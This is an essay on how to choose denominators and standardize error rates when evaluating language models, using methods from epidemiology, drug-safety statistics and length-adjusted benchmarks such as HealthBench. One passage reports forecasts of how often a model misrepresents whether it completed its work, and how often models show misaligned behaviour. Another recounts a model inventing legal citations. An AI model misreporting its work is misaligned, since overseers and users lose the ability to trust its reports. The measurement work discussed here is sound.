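The choice between the two denominators can change whether a hospital appears to have improved. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient-days in a month, 4,000 catheter-days and 12 catheter infections. Its staff then start removing catheters as soon as patients can manage without them. The next month has 10,000 patient-days, 2,500 catheter-days and 9 infections. The rate per 1,000 patient-days falls from 1.2 to 0.9, while the rate per 1,000 catheter-days rises from 3.0 to 3.6. Fewer patients caught an infection, but the rate per catheter-day rose because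 the catheter-days that the staff eliminated were mostly low-risk.

A language model's error rate per claim can rise when it stops stating obvious facts. If it drops claims that were nearly always right, its answers contain no more errors than before, but a larger share of the remaining claims is wrong.

### Side effects in drug trials

Patients in drug trials stay under observation for different lengths of time. The simplest estimate of the risk of a side effect is the incidence proportion, the number of patients who had it divided by the number of patients in the group. The exposure-adjusted rate $\lambda$ instead divides the number who had it by the patients' total time at risk. If this rate is constant, the risk over a period $\tau$ is $1-e^{-\lambda\tau}$.

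For the five people above, the incidence proportion is 40%. The exposure-adjusted rate is 0.143 per year, which gives a four-year risk of $1-e^{-0.571}$, or 44%. The Kaplan-Meier method doesn't assume a constant rate. It multiplies together the proportions of at-risk people who stayed well each time someone fell ill. At the first illness, at the end of year one, four of the five people stayed well. By year three, one person had moved away and three were still at risk, of whom two stayed well. The chance of staying well for all four years is 4/5 × 2/3 = 53%, so the risk is 47%.

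The 47% is reasonable if person 5 moved away, because that person could have fallen ill later without the researchers knowing. Statisticians call such an observation censored. But if person 5 had died after two years, no later illness would have been possible, and the right estimate would be 40%. Death here is a competing event, one that prevents the event of interest. A fourth method, the Aalen-Johansen estimator, gives 47% for the move and 40% for the death.

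The SAVVY project, a collaboration between drug companies and universities, measured how much the choice of method changes the estimate. In *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues (2021) applied these methods to 186 types of side effect in 17 trials and divided each estimate by the Aalen-Johansen one. They counted death as a competing event, along with any event related to the disease or the treatment that ended the recording of side effects.

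| Method | Average ratio to the Aalen-Johansen estimate |
|---|---|
| Incidence proportion | 0.97 |
| Kaplan-Meier | 1.21 |
| Constant rate, ignoring competing events | 2.10 |
| Constant rate, with a second rate for competing events | 1.13 |

The usual exposure-adjusted rate, in the third row, doubled the estimated risk on average. Most of the excess disappeared once the calculation included competing events, so ignoring them caused more of the error than assuming a constant rate did. European drug labels sort side effects into categories such as "common" (1% to 10%) and "very common" (at least 10%), and the usual rate put 38 of the 186 into too high a category.

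The crude incidence proportion did surprisingly well, but Stegherr and colleagues warn against relying on it. Most of the trials were in cancer, where competing events often ended the recording before censoring could. On average, about 53% of patients had a competing event and about 32% were censored. The incidence proportion could also be far off in individual cases. For one side effect, which 3 of 274 patients had, it was 1.1%, while the Aalen-Johansen estimate was 3.7% and the Kaplan-Meier estimate was 20.8%.

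Comparing two treatments with the same flawed method doesn't reliably cancel the error. Rufibach and colleagues report that Kaplan-Meier estimates understated the ratio of risks between treatment groups by up to a factor of four. They also looked at six guidelines on reporting drug safety, which all mention that patients' observation times differ but don't mention competing events.

### What dividing by text assumes

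The response-level error rate needs no correction if the model finished every answer by itself, because there are no later claims that could be wrong. If a token limit cut off many of the answers, the measured rate underestimates the rate for complete answers, because the model would have written more and could have made errors there.

Converting a claim-level rate into a response-level one is riskier. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of getting each claim wrong and an 8% chance of ending its answer after each claim. Its answers average 12.5 claims, although a few run to 50 or more. An answer with 50 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, but most answers are much shorter, and only 20% of all answers contain an error. An evaluator who assumed that every answer had 50 claims would overestimate the risk about threefold, much as the constant-rate method did for some side effects.

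An exposure-adjusted rate allows a fair comparison between systems only under two assumptions. One is that the rate is constant over the exposure, so that 1,000 claims from a hundred short answers should contain as many errors as 1,000 claims from ten long ones. This is not true of flights. ETSC reports that planes are at much higher risk around take-off and landing than when cruising, so short flights are more dangerous per kilometre, and below about 600 kilometres the train is safer. Long answers often show the opposite pattern. Their later claims tend to be less reliable, which makes a system that writes short answers look better per claim.

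The other assumption is that the reason for stopping is unrelated to the event. A model that stops when its confidence is low breaks this assumption, even if its error rate is constant within every answer. Suppose models A and B have the same knowledge, and each gets 2% of its claims wrong about a famous person and 20% wrong about an obscure one, but model B cuts its answer short when the person is obscure.

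| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about the famous person | 20 | 20 |
| Claims about the obscure person | 20 | 5 |
| Expected wrong claims in both answers | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Pooled claim-level error rate | 11% | 5.6% |

The 5.6% figure correctly describes the text that B produces, and B's users do benefit from its caution. But it would be a wrong prediction if someone asked B for 20 claims about each person, because B would then get 11% wrong, like A. The averaged rate is 11% for both models, but only because B wrote something about both people. If B had declined to write about the obscure person, its pooled and averaged rates would both be 2%.

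### Estimating the effect of length

Instead of dividing by length, an evaluator can estimate how the number of errors depends on it. A simple model is

$$\log \mathrm{E}[k_i] = a_{\text{system}} + \alpha \log(\text{length}_i)$$

where $\mathrm{E}[k_i]$ is the expected number of errors in response $i$, $a_{\text{system}}$ is a constant for each system, and $\text{length}_i$ is the response's length in tokens, words or claims. Doubling the length multiplies the expected number of errors by $2^\alpha$. The difference between two systems' constants gives the ratio of their errors at equal length.

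The usual denominators each fix the value of $\alpha$. Dividing errors by length assumes that $\alpha = 1$, so an answer twice as long has twice as many errors. Counting errors per response assumes that $\alpha = 0$, so length makes no difference. Epidemiologists who model event counts also usually fix $\alpha$ at 1, but they could estimate it instead.

In Zhao and colleagues' GPT-4o biographies, the share of wrong claims rose from 5.5% to 9.5% when the requested length grew fivefold. If claims are proportional to words, the number of errors grew by a factor of 5 × 9.5/5.5 = 8.6. This gives a rough estimate of $\alpha = \ln 8.6 / \ln 5$, or about 1.3.

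To see how such a value affects a comparison, suppose system A averages 1 error per 200-word answer and system B averages 3.6 errors per 600-word answer. The table compares B's 3.6 errors with the number A would be expected to make in 600 words.

| Assumed $\alpha$ | A's expected errors in 600 words | B's errors divided by A's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (errors per response) | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 1 (errors per word) | 3.0 | 1.2 |
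| 1.3 | 4.2 | 0.86 |

B makes more errors than A by both of the usual rates, per response and per word, but it would make 14% fewer in answers of equal length. The equal-length ranking reverses when $\alpha$ is about 1.17, so if the confidence interval for $\alpha$ ran from 1.1 to 1.5, we couldn't tell from the data which system is more accurate at equal length.

Poisson regression, which is designed for counts, is a standard way to fit this model. Because errors cluster, evaluators should pair it with clustered standard errors or use negative binomial regression, which allows more variation between responses. The model can include answers with no errors because it takes the logarithm of the expected count, not the observed count. Evaluators have to report refusals separately because their length is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

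The bigger danger is estimating $\alpha$ by comparing answers to different prompts. If a model writes more about the subjects it knows best, the estimate may fall below 1 even though longer answers to the same prompt are less accurate. Evaluators can avoid this by requesting answers of several lengths to each prompt and fitting a separate constant for each prompt.

Systems can also differ in $\alpha$, and then no single number ranks them. Suppose A makes 1 error in 200 words with $\alpha = 1$, and B makes 0.8 errors in 200 words with $\alpha = 1.5$. B makes fewer errors than A up to about 310 words and more beyond that. At 600 words, A makes 3 errors and B makes 4.2.

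In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI adjusts for length without simply dividing by it, though it adjusts a quality score and not an error count. Answers to HealthBench, the set of health conversations, lose 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, so its score fell from 64.2 to 50.9, which moved it from first to last among the eight models compared. The penalty per 500 characters is 0.20 points on one other version of the test and 3.92 on another, which suggests that a value of $\alpha$ from biographies shouldn't be reused for medical answers or legal summaries.

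### Exposure when people use a model

Epidemiologists can usually measure exposure in time, because time passes at the same rate for everyone. Language models have no such natural measure, but there are several candidates.

| Exposure | What the rate measures | What else can change the rate |
|---|---|---|
| claims made | how often a statement is wrong | how finely the grader splits the text, and how many obvious facts the model includes |
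| words read | how often a reader meets an error | how densely the model writes, and which parts people skip |
| questions asked | errors per answer | how long the answers are and how much each question covers |
| tasks finished | errors on the way to a result | how many attempts and follow-up questions a task takes |
| users per day | errors that one person meets in a day | how much people use the model |

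The numerator has to match the denominator. A rate per word read should count only the errors in the words people read, and a grader can't determine from the text alone which words those were. Dividing all the errors in an answer by the number of words its reader read would overstate the rate.

Comparing two models by errors per task can give the opposite result from comparing them by errors per question. Suppose people need 2.5 questions to finish a task with an old model, which makes 0.10 errors per question, and 1.5 questions with a new one, which makes 0.14. The new model makes 40% more errors per question but fewer per finished task, 0.21 compared with 0.25.

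A rate per user per day is most like a rate per patient-day. It rises if people ask more questions, even if every answer is as reliable as before. Mindell and colleagues' hour of daily travel has no known equivalent here, because nobody has shown that people spend a fixed amount of time with chatbots.

OpenAI has begun to report some kinds of misbehaviour per 100,000 conversation turns, where a turn is one reply from the model. Before a release, OpenAI takes recent real conversations, removes the older model's reply and has the new model write another. An automatic grader then checks the new replies for undesired behaviour. From this simulated deployment, OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns by GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. It also expected the model to misrepresent whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

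Such a denominator makes sense for rare events, which a test with a few hundred prompts would probably miss. Even a large sample gives only a rough estimate, though. In a related study, OpenAI regenerated replies in about 100,000 public conversations. At a rate of 8.6 violations per 100,000, a sample of that size would contain about nine, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 17.

The forecasts have been reasonably accurate so far. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5's deployment and compared the results with the model's real use, the rates of disallowed content differed by a median factor of 1.2 and those of misaligned behaviour by 1.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for categories whose frequency changed by at least half between models, the simulated rate was closer to the new model's actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 8 of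 11 cases.

OpenAI samples conversations with equal probability and regenerates only the final reply, so a conversation of fifty turns has as much weight as a conversation of two. The reported rate of 8.6 "per 100,000 turns" is therefore closer to an averaged rate than to a pooled one. If violations are more frequent in long conversations, the rate over all turns would be higher.

Converting the figure into a risk per user again requires assuming a constant rate. Someone who receives ten replies a day gets 3,650 in a year, and at 8.6 violations per 100,000 replies would see an average of 0.31 violations. If violations occurred at random, about 27% of such users would see at least one. The true share is probably much lower, because people who ask for abusive text are likely to account for many of the violations.

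## Standardizing error rates for subject matter and length

A claim-level error rate counts every claim equally, although a claim about a famous person is much less likely to be wrong than one about an obscure person. A system that writes mostly about easy subjects will therefore have a lower error rate than a system that knows just as much but writes mostly about hard ones. Epidemiologists have the same problem with age. Older people fall ill more often, so a country with an older population can have a higher rate of illness even if its people are healthier at every age. Epidemiologists standardize the rates by recalculating them as if all the populations had the same mix of ages.

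Two Australian health surveys from 2004–05 show how far unadjusted rates can mislead. They measured how many people had long-term circulatory problems, such as heart disease.

| Age | Indigenous Australians | All Australians |
|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 5% | 2% |
| 35–44 | 12% | 4% |
| 45–54 | 22% | 14% |
| 55 and over | 42% | 33% |
| Whole population | 12% | 18% |

Indigenous Australians had the higher rate of circulatory problems in all four age groups, yet their overall rate was a third lower. The Indigenous population is much younger, so a larger share of it is at ages when these problems are rare. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

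### Direct and indirect standardization

Both kinds of standardization start by dividing the population into strata, such as age groups. For language models, the strata could be subjects or levels of difficulty. Let system $s$ make $n_{sj}$ claims in stratum $j$ and get a share $r_{sj}$ of them wrong. Its pooled rate is an average of the stratum rates, weighted by how many of its own $n_s$ claims fall in each stratum:

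$$R_s = \sum_j \frac{n_{sj}}{n_s}\, r_{sj}$$

Direct standardization replaces these weights with a common set $w_j$, which add up to 1 and are the same for every system:

$$R_s^{\text{direct}} = \sum_j w_j\, r_{sj}$$

Giving the four Australian age groups equal weight produces rates of 20.3% for Indigenous Australians and 13.3% for all Australians. A younger reference population, with weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% from youngest to oldest, gives 14.2% and 8.1%. Reversing those weights gives 26.3% and 18.4%. The Indigenous rate is higher under any weights because it is higher in every age group, but the ratio between the two rates varies from 1.4 to 1.8 across these three sets of weights.

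Indirect standardization keeps each system's own mix of claims and borrows the stratum rates $r^*_j$ from a reference, which could be another system or all the systems combined. It compares the errors observed with the errors expected at those rates:

$$\frac{O_s}{E_s} = \frac{\sum_j k_{sj}}{\sum_j n_{sj}\, r^*_j}$$

Here $k_{sj}$ is the number of wrong claims that system $s$ makes in stratum $j$. A ratio below 1 means the system made fewer errors than the reference would have made on the same mix of claims. Epidemiologists use this method to find out, for example, whether miners die early. They count the deaths among miners and divide by the number expected if miners of each age died at the national rate.

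The indirect method needs only the total number of errors from the system being tested, so it works better when strata are small. Suppose a system makes two claims about a subject that carries 25% of the weight. If one is wrong, it raises the directly standardized rate by 12.5 percentage points, but it adds only one error to the total in the indirect calculation.

### A reversal on identical prompts

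Evaluators usually give every system the same prompts, but an Australian-style reversal can still occur because the denominator is the number of claims, which can differ between systems even on the same prompt. In the invented example below, two systems each answer one question about a familiar topic and one about an obscure topic.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar topic | 10 claims, 2% wrong | 30 claims, 3% wrong |
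| Obscure topic | 30 claims, 20% wrong | 10 claims, 25% wrong |
| Expected wrong claims in both answers | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Pooled claim-level error rate | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| Directly standardized rate, equal weights | 11% | 14% |
| Observed errors over those expected at B's rates | 0.79 | 1 |

A is more accurate on both topics, but its pooled error rate is nearly twice B's because three quarters of its claims are about the obscure topic, compared with one quarter of B's. Both kinds of standardization put A ahead. Applying B's rates to A's claims gives 10 × 0.03 + 30 × 0.25 = 7.8 expected errors, and dividing A's 6.2 errors by 7.8 gives the ratio of 0.79.

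Demographers have a way of splitting such a gap into a part due to the rates and a part due to the mix. Writing $w_{sj}$ for the share of system $s$'s claims in stratum $j$, and using bars for the mean of the two systems' values,

$$R_A - R_B = \sum_j \bar{w}_j\,(r_{Aj} - r_{Bj}) + \sum_j \bar{r}_j\,(w_{Aj} - w_{Bj})$$

The pooled rates differ by 7 percentage points. A's better accuracy contributes −3 points and its harder mix of claims contributes +10.

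The averaged rate, which gives every response equal weight, is also 11% for A and 14% for B. The rates match because averaging over responses to a shared set of prompts is direct standardization with each prompt as its own stratum. Evaluators who report an averaged rate therefore already standardize for subject matter, perhaps unintentionally. The equivalence fails when a system declines some prompts, so a fair comparison would use only the prompts that both systems answered and report refusals separately.

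Treating each prompt as a stratum makes error rates less precise, because a response with two claims then counts as much as a response with forty. Broader strata, such as ten subject areas, give steadier rates. But the original problem can still occur on a smaller scale if one system makes more claims than another on the hardest prompts within an area.

Standardization also doesn't change the number of wrong claims, which averages 6.2 in A's two answers and 3.4 in B's. The standardized rates are better for deciding which system to trust on a given topic, but the counts better reflect how many false statements a reader of both answers would have seen.

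### Who picks the reference mix

If one system is more accurate in every stratum, it has the lower standardized error rate under any common weights. Otherwise, the ranking can depend on the weights. Suppose a third system gets 1% of its claims wrong on the familiar topic and 30% on the obscure one. Its standardized error rate is lower than system A's only if the familiar topic has more than 91% of the weight. That weighting is plausible for a test of homework help but would be strange for a test of historical research.

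Public health agencies limit this freedom by publishing standard populations. The World Health Organization publishes one for the world, and others exist for Europe and for individual countries. Using the same standard for decades keeps an agency's figures comparable over time, but the real population gradually changes and resembles the standard less. In 1998, the US government decided to replace the standard for its death rates, so newly adjusted rates could not be compared with earlier ones until someone recalculated those.

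Evaluators of language models have no agreed standard mix of topics. The mix depends on each test's prompts, which the company that built the model often chose. OpenAI partly avoids the problem in its GPT-5.5 Instant card by charting error rates separately for prompts that call for many facts, prompts where users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. Readers can then apply their own weights. If a single headline number is meant to describe what users will encounter, the mix of prompts in real use seems the most natural choice. The weights should be based on shares of prompts, because shares of claims depend on how much the systems write.

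A medical benchmark from November 2026 shows how much the weights can matter. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave ten systems three kinds of questions and measured the share of available points that each system earned on the physicians' marking criteria. This is a quality score, not an error rate, but the calculation is the same as in direct standardization because each question carries the same points for every system. Scenarios that state the clinical question carry 48.9% of the points, real laboratory reports 42.8%, and questions about guidelines 8.3%.

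Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model, came first overall with 0.563, and OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors, came second with 0.449. But OpenEvidence led on the laboratory reports, with 0.447 to Baichuan-M4's 0.374. On the stated scenarios it ranked seventh, with 0.363 to Baichuan-M4's 0.658. If the guideline questions were left out, since every system answered them almost perfectly, OpenEvidence would overtake Baichuan-M4 once laboratory reports had more than 80% of the weight. A hospital that wanted a tool for reading laboratory reports could reasonably give those reports all of the weight.

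### Comparing observed-to-expected ratios

Indirect standardization gives a ratio that compares a system with its reference. These ratios can't safely be used to rank several systems, even if the systems share the same reference, because each ratio is weighted by its own system's mix of claims.

Suppose the reference gets 2% of claims wrong on familiar topics and 20% on obscure ones, while two systems both have error rates of 4% and 20%. The first system makes 30 familiar claims and 10 obscure ones, so it has 3.2 errors where the reference would have 2.6, a ratio of 1.23. The second makes 10 familiar claims and 30 obscure ones, so it has 6.4 errors where the reference would have 6.2, a ratio of 1.03. The first system looks worse only because it makes more claims about familiar topics, where both systems do worse than the reference. If its error rates fell slightly, to 3.8% and 19%, it would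 be more accurate than the second system on both kinds of topic but would still have a higher ratio, at 1.17.

Swapping the reference causes a smaller inconsistency. A's ratio at B's rates was 0.79, which suggests B makes about 26% more errors than A. B's ratio at A's rates is 3.4/2.6 = 1.31, or 31% more. Both figures are correct, the first for A's mix of claims and the second for B's.

These ratios can hide abstention. A topic on which a system makes no claims adds nothing to the observed or expected errors, so a system that refuses every hard question gets a ratio based only on easy ones. Direct standardization shows the gap because the system then has no error rate for one of the strata. The direct method is usually better for a table of many systems, using strata broad enough that every system makes a reasonable number of claims in each.

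### Length as a confounder or a mediator

If evaluators can standardize for subject matter, they could also standardize for length by comparing the errors that two systems would make in answers of equal length. Whether they should do so depends on what determines an answer's length.

Prompt difficulty can be a confounder, something that affects both which system answers and how likely the answer is to be wrong. In records of real use, for instance, people may send their hardest questions to the strongest model, which raises its error rate for reasons unrelated to its ability. Adjusting for difficulty removes this unfair difference, because the systems don't determine how hard their questions are.

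A system chooses the length of its answer, at least when the prompt doesn't specify one, so length is a mediator, a step on the causal path from the system to its errors. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect under study. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same blood pressure will hide most of its benefit. Likewise, if a model avoids errors by writing less about what it doesn't know, an equal-length comparison will hide that advantage. Standardizing for topic had a milder effect of this kind on system B, whose low pooled error rate came from saying little about the obscure topic.

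The equal-length figure is still useful. A newspaper that prints 200-word answers has fixed the length, so the models' usual verbosity is irrelevant to it. A developer may want to know whether a new model has more reliable knowledge or merely a terser style. Some tests also give longer answers higher scores just for being longer, and adjusting for length corrects that fault.

The objection based on users' experience seems stronger for a headline error rate. Users receive answers at the model's default length, including any errors in the extra text. In the earlier example of 200-word and 600-word answers, the wordier system had the lower error rate at equal length, but its users would still encounter 3.6 times as many errors per answer. Evaluators should therefore report the error rate at the default length first and the equal-length rate separately.

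Comparing systems within bands of answer length can mislead badly, even though it looks like ordinary standardization. Suppose two systems both get 2% of claims wrong on familiar topics and 20% on obscure ones, and the prompts are split evenly between the two kinds of topic. One system always writes five claims. The other writes twenty claims on familiar topics and five on obscure ones. Among the five-claim answers, the first system has an error rate of 11% and the second has 20%, although they are equally accurate on each kind of topic. The second system's short answers are all about obscure topics, so matching on length creates a difference in difficulty that the original prompts didn't have.

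It is safer to request several lengths for each prompt, as with the count model for the effect of length on errors. The evaluator then sets the length, and every system answers every prompt at every length. Causal-inference researchers call the resulting comparison a controlled direct effect, which is the difference that remains between two systems when the evaluator holds the mediator, here length, fixed. However, a model that normally writes 200 words may write unnaturally when asked for 600, and its accuracy at that length is weak evidence about the accuracy of the answers people actually get.

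### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Length adjustment became common in tests of answer quality, and the figures that follow are quality scores, not error rates. Adjusting for length usually lowers a long answer's quality score, because a longer answer has more chances to earn credit from a grader. The same adjustment to a count of errors would make the long answer look better, since it also has more chances to contain a mistake. A coefficient estimated for one kind of measure therefore should not be applied to the other.

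AlpacaEval uses a language model as a judge. The judge compares each answer with a baseline model's answer to the same instruction, and a model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Developers could raise this score by making answers longer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues addressed this with a logistic regression, which predicts the probability $P$ that the judge prefers the model's answer. In outline,

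$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \text{model} + \text{instruction} + \text{length difference}$$

where each term on the right is an estimated contribution. The adjusted score is the average predicted win rate with the length difference set to zero. If a model won 60% of comparisons and its longer answers contributed 0.4 to the left-hand side, removing that contribution would lower its win rate to about 50%.

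*RainbowPO* (2024) reports that adjusting for length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from people's votes on pairs of answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. This is decent evidence that the automatic judge favoured long answers more than people did, though the voters may have favoured them too. The case for adjusting is weaker for claim-level error rates, because a grader that checks claims one at a time is less likely to be influenced by the length of the answer.

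### Length adjustment on HealthBench

HealthBench grades answers about health against criteria written by physicians. OpenAI began adjusting its published scores for length in 2026, arguing that extra text can contain valuable information but also gives an answer more opportunities to meet the criteria, and that needlessly long answers are less useful to patients and clinicians. On a scale from 0 to 100, the length penalty described earlier gives

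$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - 2.99 \times \frac{\text{length} - 2000}{500}$$

The table gives the results for five models, from the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra system cards.

| Model | Mean length in characters | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
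| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 leads GPT-5 by 1.1 points before the length adjustment and trails by 6.8 afterwards. Its answers are 1,318 characters longer, so the adjustment lowers its score by 7.9 points relative to GPT-5. The reversal doesn't depend much on the exact penalty, since any value above about 0.42 points per 500 characters would produce it.

Other comparisons depend almost entirely on the penalty. Terra, the cheaper of the two GPT-5.6 models shown, leads Sol by 3.1 points before adjustment and ties with it after. Terra would lead by half a point if the penalty were 2.5 points, and Sol would if it were 3.5. Two of OpenAI's faster models, GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant, also tie after adjustment, at 49.6, although GPT-5.1 Instant leads 50.8 to 47.9 before it. OpenAI's cards give no margin of error for the penalty, so these ties show only that the models are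 close.

Adjusting for length changes whether HealthBench scores have risen over time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 6.2 points lower than GPT-5 without the adjustment and 0.6 points higher with it. OpenAI considers HealthBench close to its noise ceiling for leading models and recommends a newer version for clinicians, HealthBench Professional. On that version, Astra scores higher than GPT-5 either way, by 17.2 points without the adjustment and 18.5 with it.

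### Where the coefficients come from

OpenAI estimated the penalties by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitting a line to the scores. The slope is the number of points a typical OpenAI model gains when it writes 500 more characters. This is better than comparing naturally long answers with naturally short ones, because the same models answer the same questions at each setting.

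But the slope includes the value of whatever the models added. If a longer answer mentions a drug interaction that the short one left out, it deserves credit for meeting another criterion. The adjustment removes the typical gain from that extra content along with any gain from padding. An adjusted score is best read as a comparison with the trade-off that OpenAI's models showed. By that comparison, GPT-5.1's extra text earned far fewer points than extra text usually does. This is useful to know about GPT-5.1, but it doesn't imply that a patient would be better off with an answer from GPT-5.

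A linear penalty is also implausible for very short answers. The formula would give about 12 points to a blank answer that meets no criteria. On HealthBench Hard, a more difficult subset with a penalty of 3.92 points, a blank answer would get almost 16, while GPT-5.3 Instant's adjusted score is 20.2. Developers are unlikely to submit blank answers, but they could tune a system to the penalty in less obvious ways.

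Applying one developer's coefficient to other models adds further uncertainty. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained open models on medical questions and found that the models then wrote longer answers. Training raised their largest model's HealthBench score from 39.4 to 49.3. After a length adjustment, the score rose from 35.7 to 40.3, roughly half as much. Another of their models led Google's MedGemma-27B by 1.4 points before the adjustment and trailed it by 2.2 afterward.

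Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues took their penalty of 1.47 points per 500 characters from OpenAI's public evaluation code. OpenAI's system cards use that penalty for HealthBench Professional, but they use 2.99 for the version of HealthBench in this experiment. With the larger penalty, the trained model would score about 31.0 and the untrained one about 31.9, so the gain would disappear. Neither penalty is clearly right here, because OpenAI estimated both on its own models and Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used a different grader.

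They also checked whether length influenced the judges in a second test, in which language models chose between pairs of medical answers. In the comparison with MedGemma-27B, the correlation between a judge's preference and the relative length of the answers was 0.13 for one judge and 0.14 for another. These small correlations suggest that length explains little of that result. Evaluators can run this check before adjusting for length to see whether there is much to correct.

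### A reference length taken from the systems

Zhao, Yang and colleagues estimated their own slope instead of using OpenAI's. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, ordinary and detailed interpretations of a random third of the open-ended questions. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters and Qwen's from about 820 to 2,500. Both models' scores rose with length.

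For each model and each kind of question, they fitted a line through the three average scores, then averaged the four slopes. The average gain was 0.058 per 1,000 characters on a scale from 0 to 1, or 2.9 points per 500 characters on OpenAI's scale. This is almost the same as the HealthBench penalty, but the match is probably a coincidence, because the answers were in Chinese, which conveys more meaning per character than English. The four slopes also varied, from 2.1 to 4.0 points per 500 characters.

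In place of OpenAI's fixed 2,000 characters, they used the median length of all ten systems' ordinary answers as the reference. It was 1,151 characters for the stated scenarios and 1,730 for the laboratory reports. Each response's adjusted score is

$$S^{\text{adj}} = \max\bigl(0,\; S - \beta\,(L - L_0)\bigr)$$

where $S$ is the original score, $\beta$ the slope, $L$ the length and $L_0$ the reference length. Responses with a safety-critical error stay at zero however short they are.

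The choice of $L_0$ matters less than the choice of a reference mix of topics. Except for responses held at zero, changing $L_0$ shifts every system's score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Setting $L_0$ to the median length, however, makes a system's published score depend on which other systems are in the comparison. Adding a few verbose systems would raise the median and therefore every adjusted score. A fixed reference length avoids this and lets readers compare scores from different years, provided the slope also stays fixed.

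The ranking on the laboratory reports didn't change after the adjustment. On the stated scenarios, Kimi-K3 rose from 0.442 to 0.456 and moved into second place, while Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407. That swap would have occurred even with a slope a quarter as large, so it doesn't depend on which of the four estimates is used. Zhao, Yang and colleagues nevertheless present the adjusted scores only as a sensitivity analysis. They applied a slope from two models to all ten, and point out that asking for a detailed answer changes its content as well as its length.

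## Which error rates track harm to users

An error in a long answer does no harm to someone who never reads it, and usually does little to someone who doubts it or has no use for it. Error rates don't reflect these differences, so whether a lower rate means less harm depends on how people use the answers.

### Expected harm of an answer

The expected harm of response $i$ is a sum over its $k_i$ wrong claims:

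$$H_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k_i} P_j(\text{read}) \cdot P_j(\text{believed}) \cdot P_j(\text{acted on}) \cdot \text{severity}_j$$

$P(\text{believed})$ is the probability that someone who reads the claim accepts it, $P(\text{acted on})$ is the probability that someone who accepts it then relies on it, and severity is the resulting damage. For example, a person might have a 50% chance of reading a wrong price, an 80% chance of believing it if they read it, and a 10% chance of relying on it if they believe it. If relying on it loses them 200 euros, the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 200 = 8 euros.

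Each of the usual error rates is proportional to average harm under different assumptions. Harm is proportional to errors per response if the product of the four factors is on average the same for every error. This assumes that people read long answers as completely as short ones and believe them equally.

Suppose instead that someone reads one passage of $m$ claims, however long the answer is, and that errors are as common there as in the rest of the answer. This reader meets $m k_i/n_i$ wrong claims on average. The mean over all responses is $m\bar{R}_{\text{claim}}$, so harm is proportional to the averaged claim-level rate. The pooled rate would give long answers extra weight, even though this reader reads no more of them than of short ones. By the same reasoning, someone who reads a fixed number of words from each answer meets errors in proportion to an averaged token-level rate.

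The sum overstates harm if one error ruins the whole answer, because a second error adds no damage. Harm is then proportional to the response-level rate.

The three invented systems that each ranked first under some unit suit different users. System A makes 30 claims in 400 tokens, B makes 10 in 80, and C makes 12 in 600. For the second row below, we assume that every answer from a given system has the same number of claims.

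| What someone does | A | B | C | Least harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a whole answer in which each error does separate damage | 1.5 errors | 0.8 errors | 0.9 errors | B |
| Reads five claims from an answer | 0.25 errors | 0.40 errors | 0.38 errors | A |
| Reads 2,000 tokens | 7.5 errors | 20 errors | 3 errors | C |
| Needs an answer without any errors | 60% fail | 45% fail | 50% fail | B |

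C's advantage in the third row is a poor reason to choose it, because 2,000 tokens of C's text contain only 40 claims, compared with 250 in B's.

### A court filing and a drug dose

In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One invented decision is enough to discredit a brief, and a second usually does less damage than the first. For a lawyer who files the text without checking it, the best measure is therefore the share of briefs with at least one invented citation.

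Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI. It counts each case once, however many citations the model invented, so the count resembles the numerator of a response-level rate. But nobody records how many filings people draft with AI, so there is no denominator. A growing number of cases could mean that the models are getting worse, that more people are using them, or that judges are getting better at noticing the errors.

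The response-level rate fits less well when the lawyer checks the citations. Suppose each invented citation has a probability $q$ of slipping past the lawyer, independently of the others. A brief with $k$ of them then goes to court with at least one left in with probability

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

which is close to $qk$ when $qk$ is small. Errors per response then become the better guide, even though a single error is still enough to ruin the brief. For example, one tool might invent a single citation in 20% of briefs, and another might invent six at once in 5% of briefs. The second is four times as safe for a lawyer who checks nothing. For a lawyer who catches 95% of invented citations, the first tool leaves an error in 1.0% of briefs and the second in 1.3%.

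That reversal holds only if the lawyer treats each citation separately. Most lawyers who found one invented case would recheck all the other citations. The second tool would then be much safer, because its errors would get through only if the lawyer missed all six. Clustered errors can therefore protect a careful user, and none of the usual rates reflects this.

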